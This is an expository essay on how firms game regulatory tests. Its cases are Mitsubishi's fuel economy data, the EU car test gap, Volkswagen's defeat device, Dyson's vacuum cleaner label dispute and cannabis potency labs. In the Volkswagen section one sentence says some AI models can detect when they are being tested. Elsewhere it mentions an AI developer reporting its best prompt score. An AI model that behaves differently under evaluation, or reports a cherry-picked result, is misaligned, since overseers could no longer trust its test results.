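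The engineers used this approach two days later for an electric truck. But on 6 May, someone on the team developing the RVR, a small sport utility vehicle, told the testers to measure it with no cap on the number of runs. For one version of the larger Pajero, they made about five runs and kept the lowest three. On 9 May the department agreed at a meeting to follow the government's approach, but the next day testers measured another version of the RVR the old way.

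The table below gives the errors calculated for repeated runs, in standard deviations of a single run. Wind and temperature affect several runs in a row, so real runs are not perfectly independent and these figures are only a guide.

| Measurement | Runs | Runs kept | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing body | About 5 | Three around the median | 0 |
| Pajero (short version) | About 5 | Lowest three | −0.55 |
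| RVR | Up to 33 | Lowest three | −1.72 |
| Mirage (data from March 2012) | 70 | Apparently the lowest three | −2.05 |

After selecting among the coasting runs, Mitsubishi also selected among the laboratory tests. It put each car on the rollers several times and published the best fuel economy result.

Mitsubishi's retest of the Mirage, a small car, gave 26.0 kilometres per litre, about 8 percent more than the 24.0 from the official test. The catalogue value was 25.4, so the car exceeded its advertised fuel economy in Mitsubishi's test but fell short of it in the official one. These figures come from the transport ministry's results table, MLIT's *三菱 現行生産車９車種【ガソリン車】 確認試験結果*. The ministry found that eight of the nine models fell short of their catalogue values, by 4.2 percent on average and 8.8 percent at most, as Fortune (2016) reported. The largest shortfall was for a version of the RVR,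 which achieved 14.6 kilometres per litre instead of 16.0.

Selecting coasting runs accounts for an unknown share of the Mirage's 2.0 kilometres per litre. Some came from selecting the best laboratory test, and differences between the cars may also have contributed. The engineers' intentions are clearer than in most cases, because they had written software to find the most favourable runs and kept using this approach after the government had explained a neutral one. The ministry suspected that they were trying to bring the new results closer to the catalogue values.

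### Selection and falsification

Keeping the lowest three of 33 runs differs from inventing a number, because the car did coast that freely three times and anyone who repeated the procedure would get a similar result. This selection may even have met the numerical conditions of the legal method, which set a minimum number of runs but no maximum. The lowest runs would usually be close enough together to pass the check on coasting times.

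The ministry nevertheless called the 2012 software improper. Ishii explains that the law was meant to exclude abnormal values, whereas the software reported them as the result without checking whether they were valid. This objection rested more on the rule's purpose than on its wording. According to MLIT's *自動車の型式指定審査におけるメーカーの不正行為を防止するためのタスクフォース 最終とりまとめ概要*, a ministry task force later recommended bringing forward a new way to measure resistance that would make the aim of limiting scatter clearer, so the old wording had evidently left some room for argument.

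Mitsubishi also falsified data. The official form required coasting times at each speed, which the high-speed method did not produce, so in 1991 an employee wrote a program that calculated them backwards from the resistance figure. The program generated three coasting times for each direction, always close enough together to satisfy the law. Staff added a date on which the weather would have been suitable. For some cars, they lowered the resistance figure without any basis or calculated it without testing the car.

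The development of the eK Wagon, one of the minicars, shows how selection can lead to falsification. Managers raised its fuel economy target five times, from 26.4 to 29.2 kilometres per litre. Mitsubishi Motors' *Regarding the Report to MLIT Concerning Improper Conduct in Fuel Consumption Testing* says the staff responsible regarded these targets as absolute. For the 2014 model, engineers took a car to Thailand, where the heat lowers its resistance. The measurements were real but widely scattered, and the engineers fitted their curve to the lowest ones. The outside committee called this extremely arbitrary.

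For the 2015 model, the target rose to 30.0. The engineers lowered the curve on the graph from Thailand further, cutting one part of the resistance by another 5 percent, without testing the car on the road again. A colleague who was supposed to check their work at first advised against this, but gave in when they said that the car could not otherwise meet its target. The engineers later pointed out that some measurements still lay near the new curve, but the committee rejected this defence and treated the figure as fabricated. Mitsubishi later remeasured the car at about 26.5 kilometres per litre.

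The four minicars as a group did worse than the other models in the government's tests. Mitsubishi had overstated their fuel economy by 11 percent on average and by as much as 16 percent, according to Inquirer's *Japan*. Falsification may explain the larger gap, but the comparison is rough because the catalogue figures for the other models also came from various improper practices.

Using an improper method doesn't always improve the result. Suzuki had also admitted misconduct in its fuel economy tests, and the ministry retested 26 of its models at the same time. All of them did better than their catalogue values, according to MLIT's *三菱自動車工業製自動車及びスズキ製自動車の確認試験結果について* (2016). A regulator who checked only whether each company had followed the prescribed method would have put Suzuki and Mitsubishi in the same category. The size and direction of the error are much better evidence of whether a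 company gained from its choice.

### Measuring how common method shopping is

Neither the mercury rule nor the Mitsubishi case shows how often firms pick a method for the result it gives. The EPA had no count, and Mitsubishi's conduct came to light because Nissan, which sold some of the minicars under its own name, tested them itself. Firms that nobody checks do not appear in such evidence. Some examples also point the other way, such as the American states that chose air monitors even though the monitors made their air look worse.

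The most direct evidence would come from a regulator drawing a random sample of products, measuring each by the reference method and comparing the result with the one the firm reported. The differences would fall on both sides of zero if firms chose methods without regard to the result, but method shopping would shift them in the firms' favour. Suppose the difference for a single product has a random error of 4 percent. A gap of 1 percent on one product would then not show that the firm had shopped for a method. But across 400 products, the standard error of the average is 4 ÷ √400, or 0.2 percent, so an average gap of 1 percent would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

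This would show that reported results were too favourable, but not why. Firms might choose a method for its low price, and it might just happen to give low readings. Researchers would therefore need to compare firms that use similar methods but have different amounts to gain. The German banking study did this by comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower. For water permits, researchers could compare how often old methods are used by plants close to the mercury criterion and by plants far below it. The rates should be about equal if the reason is cost or habit, but higher among plants close to the criterion if they are avoiding a violation.

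Researchers could also study the 2014 rule, which states had one year to adopt, or two if they had to change their statutes. They could compare permit applications from before and after each state's change for plants that had previously reported "not detected" using Method 245.1. The share of these plants later found to exceed the criterion would show how often the old method had missed an exceedance. To estimate how much of this was deliberate, researchers would also need to know which plants already had results from a more sensitive method and had not submitted them.

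This information exists only if laboratories keep it. A firm's final report does not show the runs it discarded or the methods it tried and abandoned. Nor does a published result show that a cannabis grower changed laboratories, or that an AI developer tried several prompts and reported the best score. A regulator could require a numbered record of every test, including failed and unfinished ones, with the method, settings and time. The regulator could then see whether firms stop testing as soon as they pass, and whether they change methods mostly after an unfavourable result. Mitsubishi's published fuel economy results omitted the number of runs, which was the most revealing figure in its case.

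## Does a prescribed test stop gaming, and does it measure the right thing?

Mitsubishi broke the rules of a prescribed test, but a carmaker can follow the rules and still sell a car that does much better in the test than on the road. Engineers who know the test conditions in advance can improve the car's performance under them and neglect the rest of driving. Critics of prescribed methods expect this to happen with any fixed test once enough money depends on the result. They also say a regulator may choose a test because it gives consistent results, even if it measures the wrong thing. In Europe, most of the evidence for the first complaint comes from cars, and the second was the subject of a ten-year legal dispute about vacuum cleaners.

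### Eleven kilometres on rollers

Until 2017, the European Union measured the fuel use of new cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The same test gave their carbon dioxide emissions, which follow from the fuel burned. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds that repeated a gentle urban sequence four times and then moved to a faster one that briefly reached 120 kilometres per hour. The car covered 11 kilometres in 20 minutes and stood still for nearly a quarter of that time. At one point it took 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres per hour from a standstill.

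A carmaker could design for a test with long stops by fitting a stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car stops. The system saves more fuel in such a test than it does for someone who mostly drives on motorways, so the official figure overstated the benefit for many drivers. Fitting one is not improper, and it does save fuel in towns.

The rules also contained tolerances, because no laboratory can reproduce conditions exactly. The driver could stray from the set speed by 2 kilometres per hour. The laboratory could be between 20 and 30°C, and a warmer engine uses less fuel. The car could start with a full battery, so the engine used little fuel to recharge it. Cars were grouped into weight classes, so a car just under a boundary was tested as if it were lighter. Heavy optional extras didn't count towards the weight. The manufacturer could also declare a figure up to 4 percent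 below the measured one.

The law prescribed the method, but manufacturers could still choose favourable settings within it, and small advantages like these multiply. Suppose a manufacturer finds five, each of which cuts measured fuel use by 3 percent. Together they reduce the result to 0.97⁵, or 86 percent, of the original figure. A car that would have scored 6.0 litres per 100 kilometres now scores about 5.2, and a driver who uses 6.0 litres is 16 percent above the official value.

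### The gap between the test and the road

Researchers usually express the difference as a percentage of the official figure:

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

The longest record comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and uses data from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* that the gap rose from about 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 to a peak of about 37 percent for those registered in 2016.

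These drivers are volunteers, and the site underrepresents company cars. That could make the gap look too large or too small in any one year, but it would not easily explain a ninefold increase. Changes in driving might explain some of the increase, for example if more people used air conditioning, which was switched off during the NEDC test. The record therefore shows that the test became less realistic, but not how much of the change was deliberate.

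The incentive to game the test certainly grew when the EU adopted carbon dioxide standards for cars in 2009 and based them on the official figures. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier report with the same title, official emissions from combustion and ordinary hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, from 146 to 118, measured on the NEDC scale. Road emissions fell by only 10 grams, from 172 to 162.

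### A harder test

The EU began replacing the NEDC in September 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Time at standstill | About 24% | About 13% |
| Weight of optional extras | Ignored | Included |

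The gap shrank to about 8 percent for cars registered in 2018, but most of this improvement came from the new test procedure rather than the cars. The ICCT calculates that the WLTP gives a figure about 1.21 times as high as the NEDC for the same car. The average car of 2022, which emitted 162 grams on the road, would have an official value of 118 under the NEDC and about 143 under the WLTP. Its gap is 37 percent under the NEDC, the same as at the 2016 peak, and about 13 percent under the WLTP.

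The gap under the new test grew from 8 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2022, according to the ICCT's earlier studies. Most of this rise could have come from the end of one kind of gaming, in which carmakers declared inflated WLTP values around 2018. Without that overstatement of about 4.5 percent, the 2018 gap would have been about 1.08 × 1.045 − 1, or 13 percent. Critics could still take the rise as a sign that carmakers were learning to exploit the WLTP too, but new gaming isn't needed to explain most of it.

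### What the fuel meters recorded

New cars in the EU have had to carry a fuel consumption meter since 2021. It records the fuel used and distance driven over the car's life, and garages, inspectors or the manufacturer's wireless systems collect the readings. The European Environment Agency says the data reported for 2024 cover 9.9 million vehicles, about 9 million of them cars.

Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the European carmakers' association, ACEA, objected to the ICCT's use of drivers' records. ACEA said that the records were not fully representative and that the meters were the only official source. Díaz and colleagues later analysed meter readings from 7.8 million cars and found a gap of 18 to 19 percent for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids. This was larger than the 11 to 12 percent that drivers' records on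 Spritmonitor.de gave for the same years.

| Year of registration | Gap for combustion cars and ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The gap depends somewhat on how researchers calculate it. The 19 percent figure for 2023 weights each model by its sales. A plain average of the cars in the sample gives about 23 percent, probably because only 13 percent of that year's combustion cars had reported data, and expensive models with wireless systems were more likely to be among them. The European Commission's first batch of data, from about 617,000 cars, showed gaps of 23.7 percent for petrol and 18.1 percent for diesel, InsideEVs reported.

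The choice of average makes little difference for plug-in hybrids. The European Environment Agency (2026) published the readings for 2024 in September. In those readings, plug-in hybrids registered that year emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* by Transport & Environment (T&E). T&E puts conventional cars at 169 grams on the road. Between the 2023 and 2024 models, the official figure for plug-in hybrids fell by 4 grams while the road figure rose by 7.

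The cause is mainly one number in the calculation. A plug-in hybrid runs on its battery until the charge is low and then on its engine, so the laboratory tests it both ways. The rules combine the results using a "utility factor", the share of driving they assume to be electric. LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the formula:

official emissions = utility factor × battery-mode emissions + (1 − utility factor) × engine-mode emissions

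Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 180 grams in engine mode. With a utility factor of 85 percent, its official figure is 27 grams. If its owners drive only 25 percent of the distance on electricity, it emits 135 grams, five times as much, even if both laboratory measurements are perfect. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles* reports that about a million such cars used 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres on average, compared with roughly 7 for combustion cars.

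The assumption can save carmakers a lot of money. If a tenth of a carmaker's sales are plug-in hybrids, counting them at 24 grams instead of 145 lowers its fleet average by about 12 grams. A carmaker that misses its fleet target is fined €95 for each gram over the target, multiplied by the number of new cars it sells, so the reduction could save it up to about €1,150 per car. The carmaker doesn't have to deceive anyone, because regulators wrote the formula and owners decide how often to charge.

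### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen went further by installing a defeat device, the software that detected emissions tests and led to the diesel scandal. The pollutants were nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

The official emissions test was easy for software to detect. On rollers, a car's driven wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still, and its speed follows a published pattern. The EPA said in 2015 that Volkswagen's software tracked the steering, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. In ordinary driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them.

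In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the ICCT fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed in the Californian regulator's laboratory, so repeating the official test, however carefully, would not have exposed the problem.

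Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the cars again and still found high emissions on the road. American regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted using software to cheat the emissions test. About 11 million cars worldwide contained that software.

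Road measurements are much less repeatable than laboratory ones, because hills, weather and traffic change from trip to trip. But none of these could plausibly multiply emissions by 15, and the BMW showed that a diesel car could keep its emissions low under similar conditions. The noisy test was good enough because the effect was so large, but it would have been far less useful for deciding whether a car was 5 percent over the limit.

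### Taking the test onto the road

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test of Real Driving Emissions (RDE). A technician attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. The law sets the length of the trip and the range of temperatures and altitudes, but the route and traffic vary, so there is no fixed speed pattern by which software could recognise the test.

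The more realistic road test came with a looser limit. A diesel car may emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory. For the road test, the EU initially multiplied this limit by 2.1, to 168 milligrams, to give manufacturers time to adapt and to allow for error in the portable instruments. The EU cut the multiplier to 1.43 from 2020 and later to 1.1, so the road limit is now 88 milligrams.

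Before road testing, new diesel cars commonly emitted several times the laboratory limit in traffic. Cars approved under the new rules have since emitted far less in roadside and on-board measurements, often below 80 milligrams. Road testing probably does not explain the whole improvement, because prosecutions and bad publicity also put pressure on carmakers in the same years. But it did require manufacturers to fit exhaust treatment that worked outside the laboratory, as intended. Engineers can still design cars to perform well only under the conditions the test covers, and a car may emit more in colder weather or harder driving.

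RDE sets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, but the official carbon dioxide figure still comes from the laboratory. To check that figure, national authorities must test cars already in use and verify their WLTP values, as the European Commission explains in its first report on real-world emissions. These tests can catch a manufacturer that submitted an unusually efficient car for approval. Because they repeat the same procedure, they can't correct a test that looks realistic but that every car passes for reasons other than low emissions on the road.

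A ban on cheating works only if it is enforced. European law already prohibited defeat devices when Volkswagen installed them, except for software needed to protect the engine from damage. Manufacturers read this exception broadly, and in December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover protection against ordinary wear or clogging.

After the Mitsubishi case, Japan raised the maximum fine for companies that make false reports in its vehicle approval system from 300,000 yen to 200 million yen and gave itself the power to revoke approvals obtained by wrongful means, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Road Transport Vehicle Act*. The government aimed to cut cases of wrongdoing from two in 2016 to none in 2017. In 2024, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha admitted irregularities in approval tests, mostly for safety and noise. The heavier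 penalties were evidently not enough to prevent wrongdoing, though nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them.

### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

The dispute over the EU energy label for vacuum cleaners was about whether the prescribed test measured the right thing, not about cheating by manufacturers. From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry a label based on their electricity use, adjusted for how well they picked up dust. Laboratories tested them with an empty bag or bin.

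Dyson makes bagless "cyclonic" machines, which spin dust out of the air. It said that bagged machines lose performance as dust clogs them, while its own work equally well empty or loaded. If so, testing the machines empty scored Dyson's correctly and its bagged competitors' too high. The directive behind the label required information about energy consumption during use, when vacuum cleaners normally fill with dust.

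The Commission replied that it had no sufficiently reliable alternative. The dispute turned on reproducibility, meaning whether different laboratories get the same result from the same machine. (Repeatability, in the strict sense, is agreement within one laboratory.) A European standard did contain a test with dust in the container. General Court of the European Union's *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021) describes how it worked. The tester fed in dust until one of three things happened:

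- a light on the machine signalled that the container was full
- the pressure measured inside the machine had dropped by 40 percent
- the tester had added 100 grams of dust per litre of usable capacity

Two machines could therefore be tested with very different amounts of dust. Suppose both hold 2 litres. One has no indicator and does not clog, so it receives 200 grams of dust. The other's indicator lights up at 60 grams, so it receives no more. A manufacturer could make its test easier by having the light come on sooner. According to the standard, the method was not meant to represent a specific point of filling. The court concluded that the method could show how a single machine's performance declined as it filled, but could not compare different models fairly.

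Dyson had good replies. Consumer organisations already tested loaded vacuum cleaners, and the EU's labels for ovens and washing machines relied on tests under load. The Commission had also accepted the dust-loading method for a separate rule on how long vacuum cleaners must last, and an independent expert who had worked on the standard testified that the method was reproducible. The court answered that the durability rule only required checking whether a machine's life exceeded a threshold, whereas the label had to allow comparison of dust pick-up and energy use across models.

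Later trials partly supported the Commission. In 2019, the European standards body reported that airflow results varied more between laboratories as testers added more dust. Electricity use also tended to fall as a machine filled, which partly offset the loss in cleaning performance. So even if Dyson was right about suction, it was unclear how much a loaded test would change the energy ratings.

The standards bodies also worried about cheating. In 2004, more than ten years before the Volkswagen scandal, the Commission's instructions asked for test methods that vacuum cleaners could not be programmed to recognise.

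### Unlawful but excusable

The General Court initially ruled against Dyson, finding that the company had not shown that different laboratories would get the same results with a loaded machine (General Court of the European Union, *Dyson’s action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling*, 2015). On appeal in 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had distorted the facts in finding that no loaded test was reproducible, and sent the case back.

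Dyson won this time. *The General Court annuls the regulation* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the test had to give scientifically valid results and come as close as possible to actual use, which required filling the container to some level. A test with an empty container did not meet the second requirement, however consistent its results, so the court annulled the rule without deciding whether the loaded test was reproducible.

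Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2021. Dyson had to show that the breach of law was sufficiently serious, and the court thought a careful authority could have had the same doubts about the loaded test. The Commission also had only five years to adopt such labels, so it could not wait indefinitely for a better method.

Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, disagreed. In her view, the Commission must have known that testing vacuum cleaners empty misled buyers, and the lack of another method did not justify using that test (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-122/22 P*, 2023). The judges instead found that the difficulty of the law and the technical problems could excuse the mistake, and they dismissed the claim for good (Court of Justice of the European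 Union, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2024).

Buyers did not get a better label as a result. In Coolproducts' *Vacuum cleaners* (2019), campaign groups proposed a compromise label that used a provisional test with a partly loaded container and left cleaning performance out of the energy formula. But vacuum cleaners no longer have an energy label, according to the European Commission's product page. Ćapeta's argument implies that having no label is better than having a misleading one. Whether that is true depends on how often the label would lead buyers to the wrong machine.

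### When consistency helps and when it misleads

A hypothetical example shows how this can go either way. Three vacuum cleaners pick up the following shares of the dust on a floor:

| Machine | Empty | Loaded, as in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Bagless A | 80% | 80% |
| Bagged B | 84% | 76% |
| Bagged C | 80% | 72% |

Suppose results vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on the empty test and 6 percentage points on the loaded test. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and a different laboratory tests each machine.

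In normal use, machine A beats machine B by 4 points, but the empty test ranks B first 99.8 percent of the time. The loaded test, which uses dust, ranks A first in about 68 percent of comparisons, which is poor but much better. This rises to 92 percent if nine laboratories run the loaded test on each machine and average their results. Averaging more empty tests would make the wrong ranking even more likely.

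Of the two bagged machines, B beats C by 4 points both in normal use and when empty. The empty test correctly identifies B as better 99.8 percent of the time, while a single loaded test again does so only 68 percent of the time. The empty test is unrealistic, but it is far better here because dust affects both machines equally.

A regulator can therefore reasonably use an artificial test while all the products on the market work in much the same way. When someone invents a different design, however, the test cannot detect the improvement, which puts the inventor at a disadvantage. Plug-in hybrids were also a new design that the old kind of test measured inaccurately, but the error favoured them.

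The loaded test's noise is mostly a problem of expense, because more laboratories or a better definition of "loaded" would reduce it. Fixing the load at 50 grams per litre, for instance, would eliminate the three stopping points, although different machines would still spread and trap the dust differently.

### Can regulators correct a common bias?

Defenders of prescribed tests can accept most of this criticism and still prefer them to free choice. If the official test reads low by the same proportion for every car, buyers can use it to compare cars, and a regulator can correct it by multiplying every result by the same factor. When each manufacturer chooses its own test, the regulator needs a separate correction for each manufacturer's test, and a new correction whenever a manufacturer changes its method. The fuel meters could detect an average gap of 19 percent partly because every official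 figure came from the same procedure.

This reply works only if all cars share the same bias. Suppose two cars both have an official figure of 100 grams, but one emits 110 on the road and the other 128. The average gap is 19 percent, and a correction based on it would give both cars 119. The cleaner car would look worse than it is, and the other would keep an undeserved advantage. Díaz and colleagues found that the gap varies between makes and differs greatly between combustion cars and plug-in hybrids.

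A regulator could instead correct each manufacturer's figures separately, using data from its own cars. EU law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could adjust manufacturers' results in this way from 2030, to stop the gap from growing. Suppose a manufacturer starts with official emissions of 100 grams and road emissions of 119. It then tunes its cars for the test and gets the official figure down to 95, but nothing changes on the road. The gap grows from 19 to about 25 percent. If the regulator adds back the growth in the gap, the result is:

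corrected emissions = 95 × (1.2526 ÷ 1.19) = 100

With a full correction of this kind, the manufacturer gains nothing from the tuning, because the laboratory result cancels out and the corrected figure is the road emissions divided by 1.19. Buyers could still use the prescribed test for information, but fuel-meter readings would determine compliance. Manufacturers could fairly object that their results now depended on how fast their customers drive and whether they plug in their cars.

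Regulators also have to apply the correction. The EU planned to lower the utility factor for plug-in hybrids on 29 November 2026, based on evidence from real driving. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing this until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission said the delay would give manufacturers "temporary short-term flexibility" and encourage longer electric ranges (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal.

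The freeze was not yet final at the start of December. LeRaffl says that a committee was due to vote on it on 8 December, and that member states and the European Parliament could still object. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission says it will update the factors regularly from real-world data starting in 2030. The case supports half of the defenders' reply. The EU measured its test's bias with millions of cars and knew which number to change, but a bias that regulators can correct may still survive for years if an industry benefits from it.

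The bias from a privately chosen method can sometimes be measured, as Behn and colleagues did for the German banks. But that bias differed from bank to bank, so a correction based on the average would have been too large for the careful banks and too small for others.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would measure the same cars with the prescribed test, a method that the manufacturer chose and justified, and the fuel meter. European data can't provide this comparison, because every manufacturer in Europe uses the prescribed test.

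Such an experiment should measure how much the gap varies between manufacturers, as well as its average size. Suppose three manufacturers have gaps of 17, 19 and 21 percent under the prescribed test, and gaps of −2, 5 and 18 percent under their own methods. The private methods have a smaller average gap, 7 percent instead of 19. But after subtracting the average, the prescribed test leaves errors of at most 2 points and the private methods leave errors of up to 11, so the prescribed test would be better for comparing cars. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several years, because if each manufacturer's gap stayed the same, a regulator could correct the private results too.

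To find out whether carmakers design for the test, an authority could make small, unannounced changes to it, such as running the same speeds in a different order, starting with a warm engine or running the test ten minutes longer. Fuel use will change a little for any car. If it rises much more for models designed after the test became public than for older ones with similar engines, the newer models' official figures are probably due in part to the original test conditions.

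Dyson gave the Commission a comparison of 80 vacuum cleaner models in 2012. Researchers could test a large sample both empty and loaded with dust, using enough laboratories to average out the variation in results. If the two tests rank the models in nearly the same order, the empty test does little harm to buyers. If bagless machines consistently rank higher when loaded, the regulator should use the loaded test even though its results vary more.

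## Does it matter more who runs the test?

In many industries, the regulated party chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its compliance. Some people think this does more harm than free choice of test method. They argue that a laboratory that loses clients whenever it reports unfavorable results will find a way to report favorable ones under any method. Others think laboratories get different results mostly because they work differently, so a common method would leave regulated parties little reason to shop around for a favorable laboratory.

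Two reforms provide evidence on this. In 2024 California made all its cannabis laboratories use one method to measure the potency of dried flower, but sellers could still choose the laboratory. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator kept the same test methods but changed who chose, paid and checked the testers.

### Potency labels

Cannabis with more THC, its main intoxicating compound, sells for more. ERA Economics' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2026), prepared for California's cannabis regulator, assumes that the price of flower rises roughly in proportion to the THC on its label, so growers want that number to be high. The amount of THC in a gram of flower doesn't depend on the test method, so an inflated label is factually wrong.

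Limbacher, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial cannabis product testing*, had an independent laboratory test 74 products that people had bought from licensed shops in Colorado:

| Product | Samples | Median THC on label | Median THC measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 35 | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Edibles | 29 | 10.0 mg | 9.1 mg |
| Concentrates | 10 | 74.3% | 72.6% |

Colorado lets labels differ from the contents by 15 percent, and the flower fell significantly outside that range. THC breaks down in storage, which could explain part of the gap, although the gap did not visibly grow with the time between purchase and testing. Volunteers supplied the samples, so they may not represent the market. But other tests also found less THC than the labels stated. *Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 Colorado flower products and found that 78 percent had labels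 that were too high. In California, Infinite Chemical Analysis Labs, which competes with the laboratories whose results it was in effect disputing, tested more than 150 flower samples from shops in 2022 and found that 87 percent contained less than the labeled amount, according to mg Magazine.

These studies don't show whether the cause was the method, the laboratory or the grower. *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2018) found that some laboratories consistently reported more THC than others, and that differences in growers and strains did not explain the gap. The gap could still come from an honest difference in method. For example, if 100 grams of flower contain 20 grams of THC and 12 grams of water, a laboratory would report 20 percent THC by total weight but 22.7 percent by dry weight.

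The results of a later study are harder to explain by differences in method. Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, found unusually many results just above 20 percent in Washington and Nevada, and unusually few just below. A method that reads 10 percent high would turn 15 percent into 16.5 and 25 into 27.5, but it would not cluster results just above 20. The clustering occurred at only some laboratories, even among samples from the same growers. It was strongest at two Washington laboratories whose licences the state had recently suspended, as Schwabe and colleagues note. This suggests that some laboratories were adjusting results, or choosing which ones to report, to get above 20 percent.

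### California's standard method

The California Legislature's *CA SB544*, signed into law in October 2021, ordered the state's Department of Cannabis Control to establish a standard method for all testing laboratories. The department's *Additional Modifications to Proposed Regulations* (2023) forbade laboratories to alter the method and required them to use the method's specified sample size. Laboratories had to start using the method on 1 January 2024.

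The method applies only to dried flower and to pre-rolled joints without added extracts. The department had planned to cover more products, but commenters wanted further study of the method's accuracy on infused ones, according to Cannabis Law Report (2022). The Department of Cannabis Control's *Standard cannabinoid test method and operating procedures* also allows laboratories to adjust settings such as the detector's wavelength and the injection volume to suit their equipment, as long as the instrument still separates the compounds well enough.

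Laboratory managers objected before the rule took effect. Cannabis Business Times reported that at least six commenters at a public hearing said the rule would not stop fraudulent results, and that some expected honest laboratories to bear the expense while inflated results continued.

They were partly right. ERA Economics compared flower tests from 2023 with those from the first nine months of 2024:

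| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 29 | 23 |
| Passed flower tests | 41,811 | 29,880 |
| Average THC reported | 32.0% | 29.4% |
| Share of tests at suspicious laboratories | Over 50% | 23.3% |

ERA Economics counted a laboratory as suspicious if its results had an odd statistical pattern or the state had revoked its licence. It used the share of tests done at these laboratories to estimate how common lab shopping is. This share is only a proxy, because odd results don't prove cheating and a grower may have shopped for a laboratory whose results look ordinary.

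ERA Economics attributes most of the improvement to the standard method. That is plausible, since average potency fell by 8 percent just as the rule took effect, but there was no comparison group. The 2024 data also include six fewer laboratories. If the missing laboratories had reported the highest potency, the average would have fallen even if the method had made no difference. Comparing each remaining laboratory's results before and after the change would help separate these explanations.

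Some inflation seems to have remained. In 2024 the suspicious laboratories still reported 1.17 percentage points more THC than the others, or about 4 percent more in relative terms. This comparison does not measure any inflation that all the laboratories share.

The standard method also does not address contaminants. At the 11 laboratories with the lowest failure rates, 0.51 percent of flower tests failed, compared with 1.35 percent at the rest. The 11 may have had clients with cleaner flower. If they didn't, and the same rates held for all 114,315 batches tested in 2024, roughly 290 batches that should have failed passed that year.

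### Checking the laboratories

In 2026 California's department proposed to stop distributors from having a second sample of the same batch tested. A distributor would have to record each sample in the state's tracking system before the laboratory's staff left the premises, and the system would then block a second sample from that batch. Distributors could no longer pick the best of several results, but one who already knew which laboratory was lenient could still send the only sample there.

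A law signed on 27 September 2026 addresses that problem more directly. It lets the department test products taken from shops and check laboratories' performance, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1965* (2026), an analysis of the bill as introduced. GovBuddy's *AB 1965* (2026) adds that retailers must give customers the laboratory's certificate for a product. If the department publishes its shop test results, they will be much better evidence about labels than the averages that laboratories report.

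Massachusetts announced similar checks in May 2026. The regulator will test products and can act if the THC content is below 75 percent or above 125 percent of the figure on the label, according to MJBizDaily's *Massachusetts cannabis regulators to begin THC potency inflation checks* (2026). This range allows for natural variation and changes during storage, but it is generous. Colorado flower with the median labeled content of 23.1 percent and the median measured content of 18.1 percent would pass, because 18.1 is 78 percent of 23.1.

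### Auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure air and water pollution. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 factories, 240 kept the existing system, and the researchers randomly selected the other 233 for a reform with four parts:

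- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

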